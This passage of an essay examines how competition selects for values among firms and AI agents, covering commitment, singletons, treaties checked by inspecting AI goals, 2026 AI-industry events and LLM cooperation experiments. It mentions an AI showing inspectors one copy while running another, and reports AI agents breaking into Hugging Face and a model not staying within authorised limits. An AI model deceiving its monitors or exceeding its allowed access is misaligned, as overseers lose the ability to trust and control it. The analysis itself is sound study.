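An agent might get the benefit of a visible preference without having the preference. Heifetz and colleagues note that their theorem also covers delegates. A seller who wants only profit can hire a manager who values each sale at 3 extra, or pay her a bonus that makes her act as if she did. If the rival can see the contract, the rival sells 3, and the owner collects nearly the 18 an enthusiast would, provided he pays the manager a low enough basic salary. When the contest is over, the contract ends and the owner can spend the money on whatever he values, such as medicine or opera.

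However, the owner would like to break the contract early. Once his rival has fixed his sales at 3, the owner would earn the most, 20.25, by selling 4.5. A rival who suspects that the owner can secretly overrule the manager will expect this and sell more than 3. The true enthusiast doesn't have this problem, because she prefers to sell 6 when her rival sells 3. A temporary commitment must therefore be visible, and impossible to cancel until the rival can no longer react.

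Imitation also has to come early enough. Suppose the enthusiast is already in the market and the profit-seeker can commit before the two sellers choose how much to sell. His best response is to commit to valuing each sale at 2.25 more than the profit it brings. This raises his earnings from 9 to 10.1 and cuts hers from 18 to 11.8. Imitation removes most of her advantage, but both sellers still earn less than the 16 each would have made if both had cared only about profit.

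AI systems that could inspect one another's code might make such commitments much more easily than firms can. One could install a rule that lasts exactly ten years, and another could check that no hidden instruction cancels it. Differences in values would then matter less, because a far-sighted agent could adopt whatever visible aim was useful while the contest lasted. The sellers could also escape their rivalry if each ran a program that sold 3 when it found the same program in its rival, and 4 otherwise. Each would earn 18, but their customers would do worse because the price would rise from 4 to 6.

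Inspection would also expose the values the agent planned to act on later. A rival that could see Firm B's plan to cure malaria would know it could threaten malaria patients. Firm B could commit to ignoring such threats until the contest was over, but the patients would still suffer if the rival carried one out. An agent with no one to protect would not need this commitment.

All this depends on how much an inspection reveals. A neural network's goals are hard to work out, and an AI could show inspectors one copy while it ran another. But Heifetz and colleagues found in their example that distorted preferences survive even if others see them with limited error, or in only some encounters. Suppose the enthusiastic seller knows when her rival can see what she wants. Valuing each sale at 3 extra then pays only if he can see it in more than about 53% of their encounters, but a smaller bonus can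 pay however often he sees it.

The quality of the information may matter more than how often it arrives. Suppose some sellers sell 3 units when they are certain of meeting their own kind, and 4 otherwise. They never do worse than ordinary sellers, and they earn 18 instead of 16 whenever they recognise one another. Rare but complete inspections could therefore help them spread. Dekel and his colleagues found that a signal that fully reveals preferences can upset otherwise stable behaviour even if it seldom appears. Pardo (2017), in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”*, showed that when anyone who departed alone from the established behaviour would do worse, an almost uninformative signal can't upset that behaviour, however often it appears. For AI systems, an occasional full audit could matter more than constant vague hints about what they want.

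### Choosing the rival

With so many possible asymmetries, it is easy to find a rival with an advantage over any given agent. Carlsmith admitted that picking growth-only rivals was a little like cheating, and the same applies here, since it would be surprising if no value system had an edge over ours. One of his listeners mentioned an agent that wants only to solve a nearly impossible computing problem, whose best strategy might look nothing like anyone else's. Carlsmith replied that the assumption that agents can copy each other's strategies was never plausible for every pair of values. He recommends starting with our best guess about our own values and asking whether they have particular disadvantages against others.

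The failures can also handicap agents with bad values. A cruel regime may have religious rules that forbid a useful technology, or may spend heavily on protecting a leader whose death would destroy it. If a rival has the same moral limits as we do, or has to protect equally fragile people, neither side gains an advantage from this. Carlsmith adds that there may be no single ranking of competitiveness, since one agent can beat a second, which can beat a third, which can beat the first.

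## Could competition be limited, and at what cost?

If a rival's values give it an advantage that nobody can copy, the remaining option is to change how agents compete. A single authority could set the rules, several powers could bind themselves by treaty, or governments could ban certain kinds of agent. People might also let competition continue but keep it from influencing their decisions about what they want. All of these options need someone to watch for cheating, and how closely they must watch depends on how much a single cheater could gain.

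### A single authority

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, adds that a singleton both prevents challenges to itself and controls the main features of its territory, including taxes and the allocation of land. A world republic, a dictatorship or a very capable machine could be a singleton. A moral code that required its followers to favour one another could also be one, if it coordinated their actions and had enough followers to make joining worthwhile for everyone else.

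A singleton can stop selection against a particular value while leaving people free to live and trade as they like. Bostrom calls this reshaping the fitness function, which means changing which behaviour leads to growth. Firm B falls behind Firm A because it gives away a fifth of its 5% return. If the singleton requires every firm to give a fifth of its profits to a cause its owners choose, both firms grow at 4% and B keeps its share. Inspectors only need to check that the accounts are accurate, not what anyone values. A firm that hid its profits and reinvested everything would gain about 10% on the others in a decade, and an audit could recover that gain.

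However, the rule protects generosity only up to the level it requires. A firm whose owners want to give away two fifths still grows at 3%, so it shrinks relative to the rest. To stop selection completely, the singleton would have to cancel every effect of values on growth. Patience is one of the values that affect growth, so the singleton would have to control how much everybody saves.

A defector that could overthrow the singleton is a bigger problem than one that falsifies its accounts, because it would gain the power to set everyone's rules. So the singleton also has to look for hidden armies and secret research, and the inspectors who do this are well placed to rebel.

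Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton. He pointed to a long trend from hunting bands to chiefdoms, states and international organisations. He also expected better surveillance and lie detection to help, though cryptography might hinder. The trend is weaker evidence than it looks, because bands and chiefdoms merged partly in response to hostile neighbours, which a world state would not have. According to the 2022 argument for continued competition, the trend may well be a side effect of living on one planet.

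### Treaties and bans

Several powers could instead bind one another by treaty. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes a treaty that AI systems would enforce. Two countries would agree on its terms and build all their military and police machines to uphold them. Each country would then have to verify that the other's machines would uphold the treaty, which requires reading a neural network's goals from its connections. MacAskill expects future methods to make this possible in principle. Both countries could want such a treaty because it would help them avoid the waste of economic conflict or war.

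The faster a cheat can grow, the more often the parties must inspect one another. Suppose a treaty limits every power to 3% growth a year, and a cheat that starts with 1% of all resources secretly grows at 5%. It would need about 240 years to match everyone else combined. But if the treaty froze the size of each power's robot industry and the cheat could double its own every month, it would need less than seven months.

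Inspectors also have to monitor more than factories and warships, or they could miss the decisive move. The discussion of *3 stages of competition for the long term future* includes an argument that a power far behind on Earth could overtake the leader by putting its effort into a Dyson swarm. Capturing one ten-trillionth of the Sun's output would supply roughly twice as much power as humanity uses today.

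Rules to limit competition could ban certain kinds of agents as well as certain kinds of conduct. Carlsmith's examples include a ban on creating agents with growth-only values, and limits on reproduction, space settlement, technical progress and military power. The ban on values is the hardest to enforce because growth-only and patient agents behave alike while they expand. Authorities would have to examine the agents' minds or designs before they began to compete.

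If growth-only agents were rare, even a good test would flag mostly harmless agents. Suppose one in 10,000 new agents is growth-only, and a test catches 99% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the others. Among a million new agents, it would catch 99 of the 100 growth-only ones and flag 9,999 harmless ones. About 99 in every 100 agents the authorities stopped would be harmless. The test would also miss one growth-only agent, which might be enough to defeat the ban if it could expand unnoticed.

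A listener at Carlsmith's talk suggested tolerating all values except those of the Locusts. Carlsmith agreed that the problem would be smaller if the other ways strategy-stealing can fail didn't matter, but he wanted people to check each one. Another listener said that real agents would more often be half-Locusts. Carlsmith thought the same measures would apply to them, since competition would still push agents towards valuing power for itself. The authorities would then have to decide how much enjoyment of power is too much, which is harder to settle with a test.

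### Competing while people think

In 2021 Christiano proposed letting competition continue while protecting people's thinking from it. In his example, Alice and Bob are rivals who each have an AI that earns money, fights and keeps its owner safe. Meanwhile, Alice and Bob take their time to learn, talk and work out what they want, and later tell their AIs how to use whatever they have won. Christiano calls this decoupling deliberation from competition. It aims to stop competition from changing what Alice and Bob want, but competition can still change how much each of them has, so it does not quite decouple values from success. Alice's share is independent of her values only if the strategy-stealing assumption also holds.

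Christiano thought it would be hard for Alice and Bob to pause the contest until they finished thinking, because they would have to stop fighting and also stop any economic development that might give one of them an advantage later. Letting their AIs compete requires less agreement, since Alice mainly has to check that her own AI is loyal and can protect her.

Bob's AI might still gain control of her resources by manipulating her. This risk gives both of them a reason to make themselves or their AIs smarter quickly, which Christiano wants to avoid. They could agree on rules against manipulation, or think separately for a long time. But people learn a great deal from one another, and after a long separation neither would know whether the other had become hostile. Christiano admitted that he had no clean answer and didn't expect the separation to be complete.

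The contest could also affect their bargaining. Before they know who will win, Alice and Bob might both agree to treat the loser well. If their AIs finish the contest before they agree, the winner has less reason to do so. They could avoid this by not learning the result until they have agreed. They could also promise early on to divide everything later according to a careful prediction of what they would have agreed to without knowing the result.

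This arrangement would remove some of the benefits of competition. Christiano imagines one person who never bothers to think about what to do with her resources, a community whose habits of reasoning lead it to absurd conclusions, and someone so careless that he will eventually build a dangerous AI. Normally they would all lose ground to more careful rivals. If competition no longer depended on how people think, they would keep their share of resources and might spend vast amounts on projects that nobody really likes. Christiano found this frightening but still favoured the arrangement on balance. He suggested keeping some safer forms of competition, such as states trying to be good places to live.

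He also didn't expect everyone to support it. People who simply want something from Earth to spread through the universe do better if competition keeps shaping values, as do people with money for advertising or views that sound best in a shouting match.

### Would control last?

Selection can continue inside a singleton, an authority that has no rivals. For example, a singleton might give more money to inspectorates that report more violations. Those offices would grow and train most of the new recruits, and after a few decades the service would be full of people who are quick to see violations. This is selection because the offices differ, some grow faster than others, and they pass on their outlook to recruits. Carlsmith asks whether a singleton would have to stop selection at every level like this, and what that would even mean.

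Suppressing all competition could be worse. According to the 2022 argument, a singleton with no internal competition might rot and eventually collapse. Bostrom lists several things that limit the damage when a country is badly run: rivals may overtake or invade it, its people may leave, foreign inventions reach it, and successful neighbours show reformers what is possible. A bad singleton would have none of these checks. Bostrom suggests that a good one could keep a variety of societies within its borders, which would restore some competition under rules the singleton chose.

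MacAskill's essay for Forethought argues that a regime need not decay. Past rulers lost control because they died, their heirs wanted something else, new technology upset their plans, or outsiders interfered. MacAskill thinks all four causes could disappear. Rulers might live indefinitely as digital minds, or leave an AI to enforce their constitution. Technical progress would slow as fewer inventions remained to be made, and a regime that ruled the whole world would have no outsiders. He compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably but still settles in one slot.

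The rulers also wouldn't need permanent control from the start. MacAskill describes a government that secures its position for ten years, uses them to secure another twenty, and uses those to secure forty more, which he calls reaching lock-in escape velocity. This strategy works if the risk of losing power falls as the periods lengthen. If the risk is 10% in the first period, 5% in the second and keeps halving, the government has about an 81% chance of lasting forever. If the risk stays at 10% in every period, the government will eventually fall, but it has a 12% chance of surviving for more than ten million years.

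This requires rulers to get better at preventing trouble faster than trouble accumulates, and no government has ever shown that it can do so. Carlsmith is unsure about the common assumption that people with fully developed technology can shape the world however they like. The argument also gives more reason to think that a regime could last than that it would work well. Machines might enforce a constitution perfectly while the economy stagnated, and stagnation wouldn't threaten a regime that had no rivals.

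A lasting order might not need a world government. MacAskill points out that if territory is much easier to defend than to take, many powers could hold what they have indefinitely. Conquest would then stop changing the mix of values, and each power could ignore pressure to give up what it cares about. But selection before the territory is first divided could decide most of what happens afterwards. If groups keep whatever they reach first, the most powerful groups at that time keep their advantage, and if star systems are auctioned, the richest groups do.

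MacAskill does not recommend such permanence, and much of his argument is about its dangers. He thinks people who seek total power are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic. They could also design later generations of citizens. A dictatorship whose subjects all sincerely supported it would need no secret police, because nobody would want to rebel. Even without a dictator, parents and governments that could choose the next generation's values might make the moral mistakes of their own time permanent.

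In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) proposes aiming for "viatopia", a society that can guide itself to a very good future without yet knowing what that future is. The risk of catastrophe would be very low, many moral views would flourish and many possible futures would still be open. Reaching this state would probably require some limits on competition, because a power that pursued only growth could win and close off the other futures. People would also need to be able to remove those limits later, and *Better Futures* lists explicitly temporary commitments as one way to keep options open. However, an authority given temporary power to enforce the limits may use that power to extend its term.

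### Distant settlements and strangers

Ordinary government would be very slow across a galaxy. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, so an authority at its centre would hear of a rebellion at the edge about 50,000 years late, and its ships would need at least another 50,000 years to get there. Under Bostrom's definition, a world government on Earth is not a singleton if there are independent colonies within reach.

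Growth-only agents are harder to prevent when there are more settlements, because each settlement adds to the chance that one appears. With a billion settlements, keeping the chance of even one such agent below 1% over a million years would require a yearly chance at each settlement of less than one in a hundred million billion. The same calculation applies to a weapon that could destroy the whole galaxy, so some people think a system of government able to prevent such a weapon may have to exist before anyone leaves.

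*Our Likely Future Filter*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, considers two ways an Earth government might avoid losing control. It could let expeditions leave under permanent restrictions that prevent them from ever contesting control of Earth or starting a galaxy of freely evolving cultures. The post calls this unlikely because it "seems crazy hard". The government could also stop all expeditions from leaving, which would mean giving up the rest of the galaxy to keep its rule over Earth.

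Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes governing settlers through superintelligent surveillance on every probe, to prevent the "war of all against all" that Thomas Hobbes expected where nobody upholds the law. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's minimal state, which only enforces contracts, protects property and defends people against attack. Because the watchman travels with the settlers, it can act at once, and its software might add as little weight to a probe as the Eudaimonians' instructions did.

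A watchman would still have to remain trustworthy and capable for a very long time. If it never changes, the settlers may learn to outwit it. If it improves along with them, its goals may drift, as can happen to any agent that redesigns itself. Every probe would also need a watchman, because a group that launched without one could claim whatever it reached first.

Launching may take few resources. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's output would be enough to send small, very fast craft to every star in the Milky Way and every reachable galaxy beyond it. If the figure is one hour, a group with a millionth of the Sun's output could collect the energy in about 114 years. Enforcement therefore has to begin long before a launch, with anyone who controls that much power.

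An agreement to limit competition can't bind civilisations that don't know about it. A listener asked Carlsmith whether a society that gave up competition to protect its values would lose to aliens that hadn't. Carlsmith accepted that it would lose, or at least face wasteful arms races, if it met a fully developed power-maximising civilisation. But he guessed that life is extremely rare and that no aliens are within reach. MacAskill is less confident, and puts the chance that aliens will eventually settle our part of the universe at around 50%, at least if life on Earth dies out.

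A singleton could limit competition among its members without necessarily becoming weaker against outside rivals. It could order all its settlers to expand at full speed and still prevent them from fighting one another. It would then resemble one large competitor. It would avoid the waste of internal races but might miss inventions that rivalry would have produced.

### Too little control and too much

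Carlsmith warns that with too little control over competition, agents that give up everything for growth may win, but that too much control gives somebody the power to decide who may exist, grow or experiment. He compares this to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy said that one of them would overthrow him. Authorities that suppress newcomers to prevent a future threat may be protecting good values or just themselves.

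He thinks people tend to compare competition with their favourite form of control and forget that they may get a different one. An attempt at wise restraint could produce a totalitarian state, or a world that stops learning because its institutions, like guilds, keep out anyone with a better idea. Bostrom adds that trying to create a singleton by force among strong rivals could itself be dangerous, but so could trying to prevent one.

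Whether people should try to control competition depends on how good the future would be without control and how likely control is to turn out well. If the best possible future is worth 100, a future under well-designed limits might be worth 95 and a tyranny 10. If unrestrained competition would lead to a future worth 80, people should attempt control only if it has more than about an 82% chance of turning out well. If that future would be worth only 30, a chance of about 24% is enough. The commenter who thought Locusts would waste about 20% of the future's value was in effect proposing 80, while someone who expects competition to destroy nearly everything worth having would be closer to 30.

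Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would require a good deal of preventing or constraining competition, at least from growth-only agents, despite the risks. He thinks unrestrained competition is likely enough to be extremely bad that people shouldn't just let it happen. He also notes that societies may want similar controls for other reasons, such as to stop people from building machines that create suffering or technologies that could destroy everything.

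His critics can accept that danger and still reject the remedy. If defence is easy in space, agents with good values may keep most of what they settle without controlling anyone. Control also has to work in every generation, and one tyrant with the tools MacAskill describes might be enough to end the experiment. Another listener argued that markets sometimes reward good behaviour because firms compete to give people what they want. Carlsmith answered that markets serve people in proportion to their wealth, so if agents with other values own nearly everything, firms will compete to please them.

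One listener thought the conclusion sounded like what liberal democracies already do when they place limited restrictions on capitalism. Carlsmith more or less agreed, and said that people need the right mix of central control and freedom, even if that is a boring answer. The comparison offers some support for narrow restrictions, but it leaves out the hardest part, which is that a rule that must bind everyone forever can't be repealed or escaped by moving abroad, as a bad law in a democracy can.

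The critics seem right about permanent, general controls, because the dangers of such controls don't depend on any guess about space. There is a better case for narrower measures, such as limits on unannounced launches or on machines that copy themselves without permission. Inspectors would have to watch conduct, which they can see, and a mistaken rule would be easier to reverse.

### AI developers in 2026

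In 2026, AI companies showed a little restraint despite competing with each other. A developer that waits for better safeguards may lose customers to one that doesn't, which makes it a little like a fish farmer who uses a filter when others don't.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February it dropped that promise and would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's report *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

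In July, during a security evaluation, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The following month, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI had suspended some training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI paused more training in September after further incidents. Reuters then reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

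Company heads also spoke in favour of slowing down. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* that OpenAI's Altman had agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. On 29 September six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press described in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty. The day after the signing, Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, with access restricted at first, 9to5Google reported in *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier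 model*.

These events show that a leading company can stop for a while when its rivals don't, and that a promise to stop can weaken when rivals are close. They are much weaker evidence about values. A model that attacks other companies endangers its maker's business as well as the public, so a company that cared only about profit might have paused too. Anthropic's new policy doesn't show that its staff care less about safety, because competition can lead people to act against values they still hold, as with the farmer who switches off his filter.

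For competition to select on values, and not just change companies' policies, companies that cared more about safety would have to do worse because of it, and differences in how much companies care would have to pass to their successors. A few companies over nine months can't show that, especially when their success also depends on chips, investors and the quality of their products. It would be better to spend several years following the companies that paused, to see whether customers and investors left them and whether their boards then chose leaders who were less willing to pause.

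## If selection continues, what values would it leave?

If nobody limits competition, or the limits eventually fail, the bleak view is that the future would contain very little worth having. Consciousness, pleasure and leisure all take resources, as does looking after people who can't repay the help, so rivals that do without these things pull ahead. In 2004, Bostrom described music lovers losing out in the same way. Carlsmith compares consciousness in this picture to holiday at a very demanding firm, which gives its staff no more than it has to. But he isn't sure that a world of agents that value only growth would be so empty.

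### What a growth-only world might keep

Locusts would have to build spaceships, solve new problems and keep learning, since any that stopped learning would lose to those that continued. One of Carlsmith's listeners suggested that Locusts might not need much intelligence and could simply release a blight in each galaxy. Carlsmith agreed that this was possible, but thought that a blight with clever opponents would eventually need to be clever too. Knowledge and intelligence therefore seem fairly likely to survive. Whether other goods survive depends on whether competent agents need them or merely tend to have them.

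Play can be useful to an agent without being necessary. Suppose an agent plays for two hours a day, and what it learns saves it three hours of work. It gains an hour a day on a rival that never explores. But if another rival gets the same knowledge from one hour of planned experiments, the playful agent falls an hour a day behind that rival. The harder agents compete, the more likely one of them is to find a faster substitute like this. Carlsmith expects the same pattern in general. When two things usually occur together, strong selection for only one of them tends to produce cases where it occurs without the other.

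Consciousness has the best chance of being necessary. Any mind that can model itself and examine its own states may be conscious to some degree, in which case Locusts would be conscious too. Nobody knows whether this is true. If it isn't, agents might lose consciousness by buying standard modules, as in Bostrom's story.

It is harder to argue that pleasure would survive. Pleasure may be part of getting what one wants, which Locusts would often do. But an agent might register that it had reached a goal without enjoying it. If pleasure did survive because it guides behaviour well, pain might survive for the same reason. Leisure seems even less likely to survive, because a competitive agent would rest only as much as it needed to work well afterwards.

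Carlsmith doubts that good design reliably brings beauty, as some people hope from examples like the gazelle. Missiles are also designed for their function, and he doesn't find them especially beautiful. He gives cooperation and friendship a somewhat better chance, since being nice to others often helps an agent succeed. But it helps mainly when the others can return the favour or retaliate, which gives an agent little reason to care for the weak.

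A growth-only world could be varied. Competing Locusts might keep changing their strategies and produce something more like an ecosystem than a uniform universe of paperclips. That world could also contain war and a great deal of suffering. Carlsmith suggests that people might view such a future as they view wild nature, which some dislike and others see as a mixture of good and bad.

Selection can remove a trait without penalising it directly, if the trait is linked to something that is penalised. Accuracy collapsed in the market that charged for tokens, and across the 1,751 agents that Pilgrim and colleagues tested, accuracy and answer length had a correlation of 0.82, where 1 would be perfect. A similar link could protect a good that competition doesn't reward. If consciousness came with abilities that agents needed, it would last as long as nobody found a way to produce those abilities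 without it.

### Why one type of plankton doesn't take over

Millidge doubts that harsh competition makes everything alike. A great many types of plankton coexist, even though they compete fiercely for light in an ocean that is much the same everywhere. An organism that uses energy for one ability has less for the others, and putting more energy into any ability eventually brings less benefit. Each species also creates opportunities for others, such as parasites that live on it.

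Biologists call selection frequency-dependent when a type's success depends on how common it is. Suppose one type of plankton would grow by 10% a week without parasites, and another by 6%. Each has its own parasite, which spreads more easily when its host is common and reduces the host's growth by 8 percentage points times the host's share of the population. When the faster type makes up 99% of the population, it grows by 2.1% a week, while the rare type grows by 5.9%. The mix settles when the faster type has a 75% share, because both types then grow by 4%.

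This kind of selection preserves variety, but unlike decoupling, it doesn't preserve the starting shares. The plankton end up at 75% and 25% even if the faster type began with 1%. If lovers of medicine and lovers of opera happened to fill two such niches, both values would last, but competition would determine their shares.

Millidge compares the process to politics, where weaker parties band together against anyone who is taking over. He also points out that plankton presumably have no values. His example is a good answer to the fear that everything will become the same, but it doesn't show that any of the resulting variety would be worth having, since agents that care only about growth could fill all the niches.

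### Cooperation as a way to compete

Human values are the more important part of Millidge's case. People evolved under severe competition, which left them with affection, curiosity and a sense of fairness. He attributes this to the advantage groups have over individuals. Affection helps people keep allies, anger deters cheats, and envy makes it harder for anyone to become too powerful. Societies later turned these drives into abstract values they could teach, such as kindness, duty and justice. He adds that liberalism lets people with different beliefs work together, and that liberal societies outcompeted most others in the 18th and 19th centuries.

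Alexander counted spare resources among the things that protect values, but Millidge thinks they mostly let values drift at random, and that most of the resulting values would be strange and not what people want.

The prisoner's dilemma, a standard game, shows how cooperation can win. Two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They score 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it scores 5 and the other scores nothing. In a single meeting, an agent scores more by defecting, whatever the other agent does.

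Now suppose each pair meets ten times. Some agents play tit for tat, which means that they cooperate first and then copy the other's previous move, and the rest always defect. Two tit-for-tat players earn 30 each and two defectors earn 10 each. When the types meet, the defector earns 14 and the tit-for-tat player 9. If a fraction *p* of the population plays tit for tat, these players do better on average when

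30*p* + 9(1 − *p*) > 14*p* + 10(1 − *p*),

which is true when *p* is above 1/17, or about 6%. A tit-for-tat player never earns more than the opponent it is facing. It succeeds because it does so well with others of its own type.

Millidge recognises that cooperation evolves only under certain conditions, and AI systems would change most of them.

| Condition | How it supports cooperation | How AI systems might differ |
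|---|---|---|
| Similar power | A group can restrain any one member | Gaps in ability may be much larger |
| Gains from trade | Both sides profit from a deal | Agents with a single goal may have less to trade |
| Repeated dealings | A cheat loses future business | Agents may last far longer |
| Reputation | Others can avoid known cheats | Memories and monitoring may be much better |
| Communication | Agents can make agreements | Agents may share their internal states directly |
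| Limited computation | Simple moral rules save effort | Agents may work out each time whether cheating pays |

Some of these differences would strengthen cooperation. Human empires stay limited in size partly because generals rebel and officials keep the taxes. An AI could send a copy of itself instead of a general and stay in close contact with it, at least over short distances. Large differences in power would be less of a problem than they seem, because the strongest agent may still be weaker than all the others combined.

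Cooperation could also increase while the values that once supported it disappeared. If AI systems could read one another's minds, nobody could cheat, so anger at cheats would have no use. An AI with enough computing power might refrain from stealing because it calculated each time that theft wouldn't benefit it. Millidge thinks such agents might build something like a civilisation without values in the sense moral philosophers mean.

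AI systems might merge. Millidge expects a merged mind to reflect the values of those who join it, because an agent that doesn't care about paperclips wouldn't join a mind that does. A commenter on the talk replied that such an agent might join for a share of the result. If an agent that wants paperclips has 99% of the bargaining power and one that wants staples has 1%, they could form a mind that gives paperclips 99% of the weight and staples 1%, but anyone with no bargaining power would get no weight on those terms.

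### Useful friends

Several other commenters thought Millidge had explained cooperation without explaining the values people want to keep. One argued that evolution could have solved the same problems in other ways and produced tool-using animals whose social instincts were as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's.

Another commenter distinguished caring about a friend from behaving like a friend because it is useful. People quickly drop useful habits when circumstances change, as when someone shows them a better appointment calendar. An agent that cooperates out of habit would likewise turn on its allies once it noticed that cooperation was no longer useful. The commenter wouldn't call that friendship, even if it lasted for centuries. This is a serious problem for Millidge's account of moral rules as shortcuts, because a clever agent can abandon a shortcut. Real attachment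 might still give an agent an advantage if partners could detect it, just as a seller can gain from visibly loving sales.

Machines could also cooperate with one another and exclude everyone else. One commenter pointed out that corporations have reputations and keep agreements, but a world containing only corporations would be dead. Another accepted that competition had made people good to others of similar power, but found their treatment of other animals much less encouraging.

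The most general objection was that no natural force, whether competition or spare resources, reliably produces goodness. Someone replying in the same thread mostly agreed, but defended the weaker claim that competition can produce goodness and did so in human evolution. They added that cooperation might be a common outcome without involving humans or resembling what we call good.

Even the human example is weaker evidence than it looks. It is a single case, and people judge the result by values that the same process gave them, so they were likely to approve. A species that evolved to abandon its weak might approve of its own values just as much.

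### Evolving cooperation among language models

Researchers have begun to test whether cooperation survives selection among AI agents. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes an early experiment with three models that developers have since replaced. Twelve agents started with 10 units each and played 12 rounds in changing pairs. In each pair, one agent could give units away, and the other received twice that number. No pair met again within a game, so givers could benefit from generosity only through their reputation. Givers could see what their partner had last given and to whom, along with similar facts about a short chain of earlier partners.

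The richest six agents survived into the next generation, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. This continued for ten generations. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, generosity grew in only three of five runs. In those three, first-generation agents gave away 50%, 53% and 54% of their holdings on average. In the other two, they gave 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that there may be a threshold, though five runs are too few to establish one.

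Reputation mattered, as Millidge would expect. Cooperation among the Claude agents increased less when givers saw only one earlier donation instead of up to three. In another version, agents could punish a partner by spending units to destroy twice as many of the partner's. Claude agents did this in 0.06% of encounters and ended up richer than without the option, while Gemini 1.5 Flash agents did it in 14% and ended up much poorer.

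*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) tested four newer models with the prisoner's dilemma. Each model wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, which competed in simulated populations of 12. Strategies that earned more were more likely to be copied, and each run continued until only one kind of strategy remained. The table gives the percentage of runs that aggressive strategies won with the simplest prompt. If earnings had no effect on copying, aggressive strategies would win 33% of runs from an equal start and 67% when they began with eight of the 12 places.

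| Model | Equal start | Equal start, with errors | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |

Selection strongly favoured the less aggressive strategies when there were no errors. When each move had a 10% chance of being reversed, they lost much of their advantage, presumably because agents punished partners for accidents. Prompts also affected the results. When the prompt described a real-world situation such as a trade negotiation, Gemini 2.5 Flash's aggressive strategies won 77% of the runs that had errors and an aggressive majority. Each company's model also wrote the code for its strategies, so some of the differences may reflect programming. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain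 because the stated total of 4,800 runs doesn't match 48 conditions with 500 runs each.

The agents in these experiments could withhold cooperation from a particular partner, which isn't possible in the game used in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026). In that game, six players each start with 40 units and can pay 0, 2 or 4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund doesn't reach 120, a disaster may destroy everything they have kept. Each player's fair share is 20.

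Four of the five models contributed roughly their fair share whenever there was a risk, however small. Four of the five also contributed when there was no risk, although this helped nobody. When the instructions made clear that only the player's own payoff mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5's average contribution at zero risk fell from about 18 units to 0.3. Its earlier generosity therefore seems to have been a default response to the prompt, and is weak evidence of how much it cared for the group.

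Qwen3-235B usually paid 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. Suppose one player does this, the other five pay their full share, and missing the target carries a 90% risk that everyone loses what they have left. The fund ends at 118, which is 2 units short. On average, the player who skipped the last payment keeps 2.2 units and the others keep 2. If that player had paid, all six would have kept 20.

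If those six are the whole population, selection favours the player that ruined the group, because it still did slightly better than the others. If there are other groups, that player does far worse than their members. Huynh and colleagues found this pattern when they simulated agents that copied higher earners. In a population of six, selection gave the most weight to Qwen. With a 90% risk, the groups then reached their target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if the model was chosen at random. In a population of 30, when the risk was 50% or 90%, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which nearly always paid exactly its fair share. When the risk was 10%, selection favoured Qwen in both populations.

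They also cite an experiment by Luis Celiktemel and colleagues (2026), in which selection among individuals led to defection and selection among groups preserved cooperation. A future with many independent groups might therefore be kinder than one with a single group, provided that badly run groups are outcompeted.

The starting models are changing in ways that are hard to predict. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares 25 models across 38 games. Cooperation fell over successive generations of OpenAI's models, with rates ranging from 1.5% to 53.7%, and rose over successive generations of Google's, with rates ranging from 8.3% to 56.8%. The study did not involve selection, but it suggests that training decisions can greatly change the population that selection starts from.

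### When the starting point matters

Competition can be path-dependent, meaning that its outcome depends on earlier conditions as well as on the pressures at work. It may therefore be possible to influence the long run without stopping competition. In one game, for example, a population that starts with 5% tit-for-tat players ends up with none, but starting with 7% leads to a population made up entirely of them. Both results are stable, and competition is equally strong in both.

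According to the 2022 argument for continued competition, the future could have very many stable outcomes of this kind, because an agent's environment consists mostly of other agents. Living things still carry genes and habits from ancestors that lived hundreds of millions of years ago, despite fierce competition ever since. Even without locking anything in, people could therefore expect their successors to inherit much from them, but they couldn't know in advance which traits would last.

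Stable outcomes can also break down. In a population of tit-for-tat players, an agent that always cooperates earns the same 30 points as the others and can spread by chance. Once such agents are common, a defector earns 50 points from each of them, and cooperation may collapse. Vallinder and Hughes describe the same weakness in simple reputation systems, which fail if too many agents start helping those who don't deserve it. So a population that starts out generous also needs agents that keep discouraging cheats.

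### Good successors

Relying on a loyal AI to compete on people's behalf and return the gains to them may be a mistake if rivals that care less about staying the same will outgrow it. The 2022 argument's alternative is to build good successors, meaning AI systems whose own lives and projects we would be glad to see flourish. On this view, building them is like raising children, who will face problems their parents can't foresee and will have to solve them in their own way.

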